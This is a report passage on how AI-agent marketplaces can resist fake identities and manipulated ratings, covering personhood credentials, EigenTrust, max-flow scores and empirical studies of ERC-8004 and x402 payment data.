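Google DeepMind's framework proposes checking agents' legal owners. This would rely on an authority, which Douceur said was necessary. An owner would show a passport or company registration once and could then register agents under that identity.

Requiring official identity documents excludes some honest people, since about 850 million people have none, according to Adler and colleagues. It also creates files of sensitive documents that thieves could steal. Cheats can use AI to produce a selfie with a fake driving licence, or buy photographs of real people holding their passports. Passports with signed chips are harder to fake. But an owner who wants ten legal identities may not need to fake anything, because in many places it can register ten companies.

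Another approach maps which identities trust each other. An attacker can create a million false identities and link them to one another freely, but a link to an honest participant requires that participant's consent. The false identities therefore form a dense cluster with few links to everyone else. Maleki and colleagues list several systems that rely on this scarcity of links, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit. Someone who starts from an honest participant and follows links at random will rarely enter the cluster, so the number of false identities the system accepts depends mainly on how many honest participants the attacker has fooled.

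That differs from Douceur's example, in which any q vouchers were enough. It still requires honest participants to be selective about whom they link to. Language models tend to be agreeable, and an agent that links to everyone who asks would ruin the map. Newcomers without contacts also have trouble getting in. Adler and colleagues add that vouching is better at showing that a person exists than that they have only one account, because someone with two separate social circles can collect two sets of vouchers. A market could instead base the links on payments, so that each link costs money.

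### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from the same issuer, without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft, described how such credentials could work.

Suppose Dana wants a credential from an issuer that accepts passports. The issuer checks her passport and looks up its number in a list of those already used. If the number is new, the issuer adds it to the list. Dana's phone creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The issuer adds her public key to a separate list of valid credentials, without recording which passport it goes with. The issuer knows that Dana has a credential but not which one is hers.

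Later, Dana signs up for a marketplace. Her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a private key matching some public key on the list. The marketplace learns only that she is one of the people on the list.

By itself, that would let her sign up a hundred times, so her phone also computes a number called a nullifier. In simple form it is

nullifier = H(k, s),

where H is a hash function, k is Dana's private key and s is the name of the marketplace. The proof also shows that she computed it correctly. Dana gets the same nullifier every time she uses this marketplace, so it can refuse a second account, or a fourth if it allows three. If the marketplace bans her, the ban sticks. On another site s is different, so the nullifier is too, and the two sites can't tell that they have the same customer.

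The issuer needs some way to recognise people it has already enrolled, such as passports or iris scans. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) discusses "pseudonym parties", where people gather in person and each receives one token. Simultaneous parties meet Douceur's timing condition because nobody can be in two places at once, but they require everyone to attend.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single organisation can shut someone out of the internet. But a person could then hold one credential from each, so a marketplace that accepts five issuers has to expect up to five accounts per person. The dishonest owner in the voting example would need 21 people instead of 101. If Dana loses her phone, an issuer that doesn't know which key was hers can't cancel it when it gives her a replacement, though short expiry dates limit how long the old key works. A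 corrupt issuer could also add keys for people who don't exist, which would be hard to notice when nobody can match keys to people.

### Rented and sold credentials

The most serious problem is that real people may hand over their credentials for money. This happened on Idena, a blockchain designed to give each person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) studied Idena's records from August 2019 to May 2022.

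Every one to three weeks, all of Idena's users had to log in at the same time and solve six picture puzzles in two minutes. Bots failed the puzzles, and hardly anyone could maintain more than two accounts. To discourage people from selling accounts, Idena locked up 20 per cent of each account's earnings, and withdrawing them destroyed the account's verified status. A seller who still had the key could withdraw the money right after the sale, so buyers had no reason to trust sellers.

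But operators could still rent identities. They paid people to turn up and solve the puzzles, and controlled those people's accounts the rest of the time. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40 per cent of the accounts and about 48 per cent of the rewards. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman held its currency, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failure.

Participants could earn as little as $2 to $14 for each half hour of work. In the voting example, bribery is more efficient than creating identities because each bribed voter adds a vote to one side and removes one from the other, so the attacker needs to bribe only 51 of the 100 voters. At $14 each, the bribes would cost $714, however expensive the market had made new identities.

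*Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) proposes repeated, timed challenges for humans, on the grounds that an attacker who passes a one-time check can keep its accounts afterwards at little cost. Under the paper's assumptions, running twice as many identities costs twice as much in every period. Idena already had repeated checks, though, and its operators paid for them. Repeated checks make false identities a recurring expense, which is useful when an attacker has little to gain.

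People may be less willing to rent out a credential if they can get only one account per site and misuse would get them banned. This probably protects sites that people care about, but someone who never plans to use an agent marketplace loses very little by renting out their account there.

### Counting owners instead of agents

A rule of one account per human doesn't suit an agent market, though it is reasonable for a discussion forum. A freight company might run 3,000 agents, one for each truck, without deceiving anyone. If each agent had to be registered to a different person, the company would have to borrow its employees' credentials, and the rule would create the market in rented credentials that it was meant to prevent.

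Giving each agent a valid identity doesn't stop one party from controlling many agents either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* lists among its threats a swarm of agents that have valid identities but are all controlled by one attacker. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that proof of personhood doesn't carry over to agents because they have no body to check and copying one costs almost nothing. It treats the question of what should count as one agent as an open problem.

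A market can avoid much of that problem by letting owners run as many agents as they like but counting by owner instead of by agent. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each human at most one root credential and tying each agent to its human so that others can see when several agents have the same one. A registry could then give each owner one vote, combine all of an owner's ratings of a seller into one, and choose random samples by drawing owners first. It could also cap the requests each owner sends, so that one owner's swarm of agents can't overwhelm it.

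None of this requires publishing the owner's name. An owner's agents could all carry the same nullifier, which would work as an anonymous group label. The label could differ for each seller if the software computes it from the owner's key and the seller's name. The investment firm could then use a new identifier for every purchase but still couldn't rate the same parser twice, and different parsers couldn't combine their records to see what the firm was researching.

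World, the iris-scanning company formerly called Worldcoin, launched such a product, AgentKit, in March 2026, as Snow (2026) reported in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*. A verified person can delegate their World ID to agents, which can then prove that a unique human stands behind them without revealing who, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer gives the example of a ticket site that sets a limit per human because agents that can pay could otherwise buy all the tickets. This doesn't yet solve the freight company's problem, because its agents belong to a company rather than an individual. A market would also need company credentials and a rule for whether subsidiaries count separately.

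Moltbook shows how misleading a count of agents can be. The site advertised 1.5 million agents, but its database listed about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents, according to *Hacking Moltbook* by the security company Wiz. Wiz found in January 2026 that anyone on the internet could read and change that database. The site didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a simple loop could have added millions. It also couldn't check that an "agent" was an AI, so people could post as one by sending an ordinary web request.

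These figures show that the number of registered agents was almost useless for estimating how many independent parties were using Moltbook. A few owners with very large fleets could produce the average of 88 agents per owner, so a typical owner may have had far fewer. The figures also don't show how many agents were active. Even the count of 17,000 owners is uncertain, because one person could have created several owner records. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", which the ratio alone can't establish. Still, Moltbook already had the data it needed to report the number of owners alongside the number of agents.

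Grouping agents by owner changes c in the voting example from the cost of a new agent to the cost of a new owner. If the market accepts companies as owners and registering one costs $60, then 101 of them cost $6,060, and an attacker would still profit from the $10,000 prize.

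## Turning past behaviour into a score

Even if each of the parser's 212 ratings came from a different owner, the registry would have to combine them into a score that a buyer's agent can act on. The score should help buyers pick out competent sellers and give sellers a reason to do the next job properly, since a competent seller may still cheat when cheating is profitable.

*Network Economics*, a lecture course (Loiseau, 2016), uses a repeated game to show how a record deters cheating. Two traders who deal honestly earn 1 each. A trader that cheats an honest partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, both earn nothing. Traders value each round at δ times the round before, where δ is between 0 and 1. Honest trade with one partner forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). Cheating earns 2 once and nothing afterwards, because the partner stops cooperating. Honest trade is therefore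 worth at least as much as cheating when δ is at least 1/2.

Now suppose the market has 1,000 traders and pairs them at random each round. If traders remember only their own dealings, a cheat loses 1 each time it meets the same victim again, which happens in one round in 999 on average. These losses cancel the gain from cheating only if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 999, so δ must be at least 0.999. If everyone can see who has cheated and stops cooperating with them, the threshold falls back to 1/2. A public record can therefore keep sellers honest even if they rarely meet the same customer twice, as long as a cheat can't return under a new name.

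A long rating history is best for judging a seller's skill, because lucky and unlucky jobs cancel out, but it may do little to deter cheating. A seller with 1,000 five-star ratings that cheats one customer and gets one star still averages 4.996. If the score covered only the latest 20 ratings, it would fall to 4.8. The auction site eBay used to add up ratings from the previous six months, according to *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003). A short window also suits AI agents, because their owners can swap the base model at any time.

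### Mean, median and Bayesian average

The mean is the simplest score, but one extreme rating can change it a lot if the market doesn't limit the scale. The median, the middle rating, barely changes with a few extreme values, but this also makes it a weak deterrent. A parser that serves 60 customers well and invents figures for the other 40 might get 60 five-star ratings and 40 one-star ratings. Its median would be 5, even though its mean would be 3.4.

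Neither rule allows for how few ratings a seller may have. A newcomer with two five-star ratings has a mean of 5.0 and would rank above the parser, which averages 4.9 over 212. A Bayesian average corrects this by starting every seller with some imaginary ratings at a typical value:

score = (w × g + n × m) / (w + n),

where m is the seller's mean over n real ratings, g is the typical rating and w is the number of imaginary ones. With g = 4.0 and w = 10, the newcomer scores 4.17 and the parser 4.86. A larger w protects buyers from lucky newcomers but makes a good newcomer wait longer for recognition.

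None of these rules protects much against a Sybil attack. The 200 false five-star ratings that raised a parser's mean from 3.0 to 4.8 also raise its Bayesian average to 4.8 and its median to 5.

Real customers may misreport too. A market could pay raters whose ratings agree, but Loiseau warns that this can reward lying. In his example, half the sellers are good and satisfy 85 per cent of customers, while the others satisfy 45 per cent. A dissatisfied customer should conclude that the seller is probably bad. But the next customer still has a 54 per cent chance of being satisfied, so the dissatisfied customer is more likely to earn the payment by claiming to be satisfied.

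The peer-prediction method fixes this by using each rater's report to predict what another rater will say. The market pays the first rater according to the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the other rater's actual report. A report of dissatisfaction implies a 54 per cent chance that the other rater is satisfied, and a report of satisfaction implies 71 per cent. If the other rater is honest, a dissatisfied customer expects a score of −0.69 for telling the truth and −0.76 for lying. But if everyone always claims to be satisfied, each rater scores −0.34, which is better than they would expect from honest reporting. Loiseau thinks independent raters are less likely to settle on this, but one owner with many fake raters could easily arrange it.

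### EigenTrust

Another approach is to give more weight to raters who are themselves well regarded. Kamvar and colleagues designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered searches with fake files. Each participant i counts its satisfactory dealings with participant j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones to get s_ij. It then converts these counts into shares:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0).

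The shares of trust that each participant gives to others add up to 1, so nobody gains influence by leaving more ratings. If a participant trusts nobody, its shares go to a set of pre-trusted participants, such as the network's designers.

The algorithm then computes everyone's score t repeatedly until the numbers settle:

new t_j = (1 − a) × Σ_i c_ij t_i + a × p_j.

Here p_j is participant j's share of the initial trust, which is zero unless j is pre-trusted, and a is a constant between 0 and 1. The sum gives more weight to ratings from participants with high scores. The last term returns some trust to the pre-trusted participants in every round.

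Suppose agents A, B and C buy from one another, A is pre-trusted and a = 0.2. After subtracting bad jobs from good ones, A counts 8 for B and 2 for C, so it gives them shares of 0.8 and 0.2. B counts 5 each for A and C, so it gives each a share of 0.5. C has had good jobs only from B, so it gives B a share of 1. All the trust starts with A. After one round, the scores are 0.2 for A, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for B and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for C. After two rounds, they are 0.456, 0.256 and 0.288, and they eventually settle at about 0.365, 0.412 and 0.223.

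Now C creates a fake agent, D, and the two give all their trust to each other. C moves from last place to first, and the scores settle at 0.311 for C, 0.269 for A, 0.249 for D and 0.172 for B.

The pre-trusted participants limit the damage. A closed group can hold at most (1 − a)/a times the trust that outsiders give it, which here is four times. C and D together have 0.559, and another thousand fakes wouldn't increase that total. If nobody outside the group trusted C, the group would have no trust at all. In simulations, Kamvar and colleagues found that EigenTrust substantially reduced bad downloads even when up to 70 per cent of participants colluded. In a network of 1,000 participants, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

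EigenTrust fits an agent market less well than a file-sharing network. People who downloaded files usually also shared some, so they could earn a score. The investment firm's agent only buys, so nobody rates it. Its score is therefore zero, and its own ratings carry no weight unless the market makes it pre-trusted. Kamvar and colleagues also assume that participants who provide good files are likely to rate honestly, but an excellent parser may have good reason to lie about its rivals. The scores are also only relative, so they show who has more trust but not whether anyone deserves it. Negative counts become zero, so a seller that cheated the rater looks the same as a stranger.

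The protection depends heavily on who chooses the pre-trusted participants. It fails if one of them joins a group of cheats, so Kamvar and colleagues suggest keeping the set very small.

### Public and personal scores

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation score can be Sybil-proof. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so that renaming the agents does not change any score. The mean is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust if it divides the initial trust equally among all agents.

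A seller at the bottom of the ranking can create a fake copy of every agent in the market and have the copies rate one another exactly as the originals do. The two networks then have the same shape, so a symmetric rule must give the fake copy of the top agent the same score as the real one, and the seller owns an agent tied for first place. Loiseau reports a stronger version of the theorem, in which a single extra identity is enough to defeat any symmetric rule.

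Some scores avoid this by measuring trust from one participant's viewpoint. In a max-flow score, each rating is like a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust, and an agent's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the buyer. Suppose the buyer is the firm's agent, which trusts a data vendor up to 5, and the vendor trusts the parser up to 3. If there is no other route, the parser's score is 3. The parser can't raise its score by creating a thousand fake customers, because none of them brings in trust from the buyer.

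The parser may still be able to improve its rank. Suppose a rival scores 4, receiving 2 through the parser and 2 by another route. If the parser withdraws its rating of the rival, the rival falls to 2 and the parser overtakes it. PathRank, which scores an agent by its best single path from the buyer, prevents this as well. A rival that ranks above the parser has a better path than the parser does, so that path can't run through the parser and the parser can't cut it.

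Only some asymmetric scores resist fake identities. EigenTrust with pre-trusted participants is asymmetric, but C still rose to first place with one fake identity.

Personal scores can't do much of what a public rating does, because a registry can't show one number to everyone and a buyer with no trusted contacts can't score anyone. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off between making a decentralised reputation system widely applicable, free of trusted parties and resistant to Sybils, and aims to tolerate Sybils rather than exclude them. The exact limits on Sybil resistance depend on how one defines a successful attack. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues revisited a 2011 proof that some reputation systems cannot prevent highly profitable Sybil attacks, and found that the proof no longer held under stricter definitions.

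Another option is to limit buyers' losses instead of trying to make the scores accurate. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that does this for any group of honest users, even if other honest groups have incompatible tastes. Each user's worst-case loss doesn't depend on the number of users and grows more slowly than the number of interactions. This guarantee suits a buyer who places many small orders better than one who makes a single large purchase.

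### How ERC-8004 works

Anyone can register an agent on ERC-8004's blockchain registries, and almost anyone can rate one. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the first version of the standard in August 2025. People from the wallet company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the exchange Coinbase wrote the standard, according to Singh (2026).

The standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that links to a file with its name, description and service addresses. An owner can sell the token, and the agent's ratings go with it. The reputation registry stores each rating as a number with up to two tags, such as "uptime", that show what it measures. A rater can link to further details, such as proof of payment, and can later withdraw the rating, but it stays visible.

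The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might rerun the job and back its verdict with a stake, or it might check a zero-knowledge proof. De Rossi and colleagues wanted buyers to choose stronger checks for riskier tasks, so that a medical diagnosis would get a stronger check than a pizza order. But Xiong and colleagues found that by mid-May 2026 no validation registry was in use on the three blockchains they studied, so buyers had to rely on ratings.

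The rules for ratings in Ethereum's *ERC-8004* became looser over successive drafts. In the first, buyers and sellers both had to register, and a seller authorised the buyer to rate it when accepting a job. A later draft no longer required buyers to register but kept the authorisation and added a scale from 0 to 100. The version now in use drops both the authorisation and the scale. Anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate the agent without having dealt with it, and the rating can be any number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸. Requiring authorisation made it harder for strangers to ruin an honest seller's score, but it didn't prevent inflated scores, because a dishonest seller could authorise its own fake customers.

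### What the registries contained by May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They also downloaded the linked files and recorded the fees, as well as payments made with x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
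| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
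| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the 173,473 registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent have no link to a file, as do 37 per cent on Base. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents have a valid file, but few list a service. Across the chains, 49,187 agents share one template description of a trading agent, and nearly all of them are on BNB Smart Chain. A declared service is only an address in a file, so the 3 to 15 per cent of agents that declare one may include some that don't work.

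Reserving a name early isn't misconduct, and some platforms register agents in bulk for their users. Registration was fastest at the start. Liu (2026) found in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* that owners registered the first 10,000 agents in less than eight hours. Liu could retrieve a readable file for only 72 of them.

Scores on one blockchain are also a poor guide to scores on another. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, Xiong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was also indistinguishable from zero for 28 agents rated on both Ethereum and Base. If the scores measured quality, good agents should do well on both chains. In *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to link these records, a developer describes having one agent with three identities and three separate scores.

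There is some evidence that scores reflect more than noise. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that more active agents on Ethereum tended to have higher adjusted reputation scores, although the analysis couldn't establish cause. Because blockchain activity is easy to fake, the finding also doesn't show that the more active agents did better work.

### How the study flagged reviewers

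A new blockchain account needs someone to send it some of the chain's currency so that it can pay fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to the account that first funded it, then to the account that first funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose money came from the same original account, even when the link ran across two blockchains. They did not count smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, as funders.

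Flagging reviewers who share a funding source can catch innocent people. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange may both get it from one exchange account. Exchanges often pay out from ordinary accounts, which a rule excluding smart contracts would miss. A platform that sets up accounts for its users could also make them look like a group. An attacker can avoid the flag by funding each fake reviewer from a different source.

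The reviewers' behaviour supports many of the flags. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder left 21,863 ratings for 312 agents, and 73 per cent of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the accounts then became inactive. The method's rule excluding smart contracts could miss these accounts unless someone traced the operator separately.

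But automated ratings are not necessarily attempts to mislead buyers. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. Flagged reviewers on Base had also rated 98.5 per cent of the rated agents that had no registration file, and promoting those agents seems unlikely to win customers. The flagged ratings on Ethereum look more like deliberate promotion, because they most often went to agents with a valid file and a service, and raised those agents' scores by a median of 16 points.

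The flagged percentages measure how many reviewers share a source of money, and the number of dishonest reviewers could be higher or lower. The 59.2 per cent figure for BNB Smart Chain also represents only 45 of 76 reviewers. Liu is similarly cautious about the first 10,000 Ethereum agents, for which one account submitted 645 of the 980 ratings. He publishes flags for unusual reviewers but says they don't establish malicious behaviour.

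### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues argue that a buyer can rely on an average rating only if it meets four conditions. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, and each must reflect a real interaction. A few dishonest raters must not be able to move the average far, and manipulation must cost more than it can earn. They concluded that ERC-8004's average met none of these conditions.

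The scales vary because the registry lets raters record whatever they like. On Base, 732 entries tagged "revenues" have a mean of 1,640, while all 2,946 entries tagged "trade" are zero. Scales can differ even within a single tag. On Ethereum, entries tagged "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or higher, so some raters evidently used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100. Averaging these numbers is meaningless, even if every rater is honest.

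If the rating scale has no limits, one rating can set the average to almost anything. When an agent has n ratings with mean m, an attacker can change the mean to t by submitting a single rating of (n + 1)t − nm. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero.

A limit of 100 prevents that attack, but the attacker can submit several top ratings instead. After k of them, the mean is (nm + 100k)/(n + k). Setting this to at least t and solving for k gives

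k = n(t − m)/(100 − t), rounded up.

An agent with 20 ratings and a mean of 80 needs k = 20 × 10/10 = 20 false top ratings to reach a mean of 90. These would cost about 5 cents at Base's median fee and $1.10 on Ethereum. Most agents are even easier to promote because they have so few ratings. To reach 90, the median agent on each chain needs one false top rating, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents need five or fewer.

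Using a median or Bayesian average instead of the mean gives little extra protection against false ratings. If all 20 honest ratings are 80, an attacker needs 20 false ratings of 100 to raise the median to 90, the same number as for the mean. A Bayesian average that includes ten imaginary ratings of 70 doubles this to 40, which would cost the attacker 11 cents on Base.

Raters can attach a payment reference or a task identifier as evidence of a real interaction, but about 99 per cent or more of the ratings have neither, and the registry doesn't check the ones that are attached. Attaching a payment reference didn't make a rating more credible. On Base, 92.6 per cent of the ratings with a payment reference came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without evidence.

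Some honest customers may not have bothered to attach anything, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments by Base's reviewers. Only 6.2 per cent had sent anyone a payment of the type x402 uses, and they had left 5.1 per cent of the ratings. The researchers treat these figures as upper limits on how many ratings are backed by an x402 payment. The share of reviewers who were real customers could be higher, since some may have paid in another currency or used a free service.

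The last condition compares the cost of an attack with what it might earn. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, median receipts were 70 cents and mean receipts were $16.74. The median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 was $0.0027, about 1/259 of median receipts. Fees are therefore no deterrent, but past receipts don't measure the profit from a false rating. With so little money involved, few attackers would have earned much. The researchers didn't establish whether manipulated scores had cost anyone money.

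### Who should filter the ratings

ERC-8004 doesn't present the plain average as a trust score. Ethereum's later draft acknowledges that Sybil attacks can inflate reputations. It describes the registry's contribution as making ratings public in a common format, and leaves other services to decide which reviewers to trust. The current registry calculates an average only if the caller lists the reviewers to include, and buyers can also filter by tag. This fits Cheng and Friedman's result well, because each buyer must choose a viewpoint.

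A buyer new to the market doesn't know whom to put on the list. Xiong and colleagues reply that the expected systems for rating reviewers don't exist yet, and that tags don't guarantee a common scale. Outside services also have to work with the same ratings, most of which have no verifiable interaction behind them, and a better formula can't recover information that nobody recorded. If the flags are right, removing the flagged ratings leaves about 87 per cent of rated agents on Base with none to analyse.

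Several companies do filter the data. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* drops ratings outside 0 to 100 and counts only tags on an approved list. That prevents the −155,000 attack but not the 5-cent one. The list also includes response time, which the standard lets raters record in milliseconds. If they do, a reply that took 95 milliseconds would score higher than one that took 20. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* expects most users to rely on reviewers they already trust, such as a known service that tests whether agents are online. This seems workable for simple facts, but such a service can't detect whether a parser invents revenue figures.

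Agent Veil Protocol's developers say it runs EigenTrust on the ratings. They warn that a single company controlling the scoring would become a new gatekeeper. But EigenTrust needs pre-trusted participants, so someone still has to choose them.

Xiong and colleagues want the registry to provide safer defaults instead of leaving everything to outside services. They recommend fixed scales for each tag, a median or trimmed mean, and a limit on each reviewer's influence, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. They would also group reviewers by funder or verified identity and limit each group's influence. They haven't tested these changes against attackers who know the rules. Grouping by funder would probably work worst, because an attacker can cheaply send money through several exchanges to hide its source. To address the lack of evidence, they propose that each rating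 refer to a payment or completed task that the registry can check.

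## Making false ratings expensive by tying them to payments

If every rating had to refer to a payment, as Xiong and colleagues propose, the parser's owner could fake a rating by paying itself. One of its accounts would send two cents to another and attach the payment to a five-star rating, and the owner would still have the two cents. A payment is good evidence only if the money leaves the rater's control. Several systems therefore cap a rating's weight at the amount the rater gave up.

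Payments that stay within one group are very common on x402. When an agent requests a paid page through x402, the server replies with a price and the agent signs a payment. A company called a facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million of these payments, worth $44.1 million, on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21 per cent of them, an account paid itself or the money provably stayed within a closed group. Another 64 per cent were between accounts that shared a funder or an unusual address pattern.

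Three accounts paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. In another group, 337 accounts sent 31.6 million payments to one recipient. It received $415,765 and returned 98 per cent of it to the account that had funded the 337. Some linked groups may be platforms that pay on behalf of real customers, so Ling and colleagues don't call them fraudulent. But their payments can't count as independent recommendations, so ranking sellers by number of payments is no safer than ranking them by stars. A seller has a lot to gain from a high rank. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026), a single server with a specially written listing captured 71.8 per cent of agents' traffic.

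### Maximum flow and the cut argument

A max-flow score can be calculated from a payment graph, which links each buyer to every seller it has paid. The capacity of each link is the total amount paid. Suppose the investment firm's agent has paid a data vendor $10 and a translator $5 but has never used the parser. A hedge fund's agent has paid the same vendor $8 and the parser $6. A law firm's agent has paid the translator $7 and the parser $4.

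One route runs from the investment firm through the vendor and the hedge fund to the parser. Its links have capacities of 10, 8 and 6, so it carries 6. The route through the translator and the law firm has capacities of 5, 7 and 4, so it carries 4. The parser's score is the maximum flow, which is 6 + 4 = 10. The vendor and translator don't vouch for anyone. The score relies on the assumption that other customers of the firm's sellers are worth listening to.

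No stranger can score above 15 with this firm, because every route begins with one of the firm's own two payments, which have a combined capacity of 15. A set of links that every route must cross is called a cut, and the flow can never exceed its total capacity.

If a cheat creates fake buyers that pay only its own parser, their payments don't raise the parser's score, however large they are, because no route from the firm reaches those buyers.

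To open a route from the firm to the cheat, a fake buyer has to spend money at one of the firm's known sellers. If it pays that seller $3, every route crosses that payment, so the score can't exceed 3. Using 300 fake buyers who pay one cent each doesn't raise the limit, because their payments still total $3.

The general proof works the same way. Let m be the total that the cheat's accounts have paid to sellers the firm knows, and let B be the total the firm has paid them. A route that starts with the firm and ends with the cheat must at some point pass from an honest party to one of the cheat's accounts. If no honest customer has paid the cheat, the only links where this can happen are the payments that make up m. They form one cut, and the firm's own payments form another, so

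score ≤ min(m, B).

The formula doesn't include the number of fake identities, but the proof assumes that the cheat controls none of the firm's known sellers. Any payments from honest customers add to the cheat's score.

*TrustChain Trust* (2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes applying maximum flow to records of all dealings between agents, not only payments. Where no payment is involved, the protection would depend on how hard it is to get an honest agent to deal with a fake one.

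### Anduin's three ranking rules

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested payment-based rankings on 66 million x402 payments made on 16 blockchains in the 157 days to late August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, and the median was one cent. All four researchers did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the dollar-pegged currency that most x402 payments use. Circle would benefit if payments in its currency became the basis for reputation.

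The attacker in this model can create any number of buyers and sellers and move money between them for an assumed network fee of 1.7 cents. It loses any money it pays to anyone else, and it controls none of the sellers that the real buyer already uses.

They compared three ways of calculating the score. Suppose a buyer has paid one known seller $4. A second customer has paid that seller and a candidate seller $8 each, and a third has paid them $1 each.

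- Strict flow is ordinary maximum flow. The two customers share the buyer's capacity of 4, so the candidate scores 4.
- Summed flow gives each customer its own copy of the buyer's capacity. The first carries 4 and the second carries 1, for a score of 5.
- Amplified flow multiplies the buyer's capacity by the number of customers who have paid both sellers, then lets them share it. The capacity becomes 8 and the candidate scores 8.

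Under all three, the attacker's score can't exceed m, the amount the attacker spends. Only strict flow also keeps the score below B, the amount the buyer has spent in the past.

To test the rules, Ramji and colleagues took the payments from the 90 days before 21 June and looked at 813 buyers who tried a new seller in the next 30 days. They checked whether each rule had ranked that seller first, out of an average of about 381 candidates. Then they added a fake seller and calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to move it up every buyer's ranking. The table includes three simpler rules for comparison. "Shared customers" are customers who have paid both the candidate and a seller the buyer knows.

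| Ranking rule | Buyers whose next new seller ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place for all 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |

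Strict flow has the strongest guarantee but isn't much use for choosing a seller. If a buyer has spent $15 in total, every seller with enough well-connected customers scores exactly 15. Such ties affected 78 per cent of buyers. The other two flow rules remove that ceiling, so popular sellers can score higher. A cheat that spends $40 can then score up to 40, but the honest sellers it has to beat may also score higher. Amplified flow can therefore cost more to attack than strict flow, despite its weaker guarantee.

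The paper's headline figures for amplified flow, 23.6 per cent accuracy and an attack cost of 20 per cent of the buyers' combined spending, come from different versions of the rule. The accuracy figure uses the logarithm of the amount paid, while the attack cost uses dollars plus fees. The dollars-plus-fees version was 22.8 per cent accurate, slightly worse than counting shared customers. Its advantage is security, since first place costs an attacker 23 times as much as it does under counting.

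The attack is still affordable. A cheat could get first place in the rankings of 813 buyers for $8,259, or about $10 per buyer. First place in the ranking of the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612 in 90 days, would cost $291. The cheat also receives whatever it buys from the known sellers, so the attack costs less if it needed their data anyway.

The accuracy figures describe an unusual group of 813 buyers. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day record, only 3,656 bought anything in the next 30 days, and 813 of those tried an established seller they hadn't used before. Ramji and colleagues removed payments that accounts made to themselves, but they don't describe removing payments within the linked groups that Ling and colleagues found. If one operator controls some of the 813, their next purchases may have been easy to predict.

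### Limiting how much a buyer can pay a stranger

A ranking doesn't limit a buyer's loss, because an agent could still send $10,000 to a seller with a score of 3. *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) uses maximum flow as a spending limit for online auctions. The marketplace flags a purchase if the maximum flow between buyer and seller is smaller than the price. It can then block the purchase or require extra protection, such as an escrow service that holds the money until the goods arrive.

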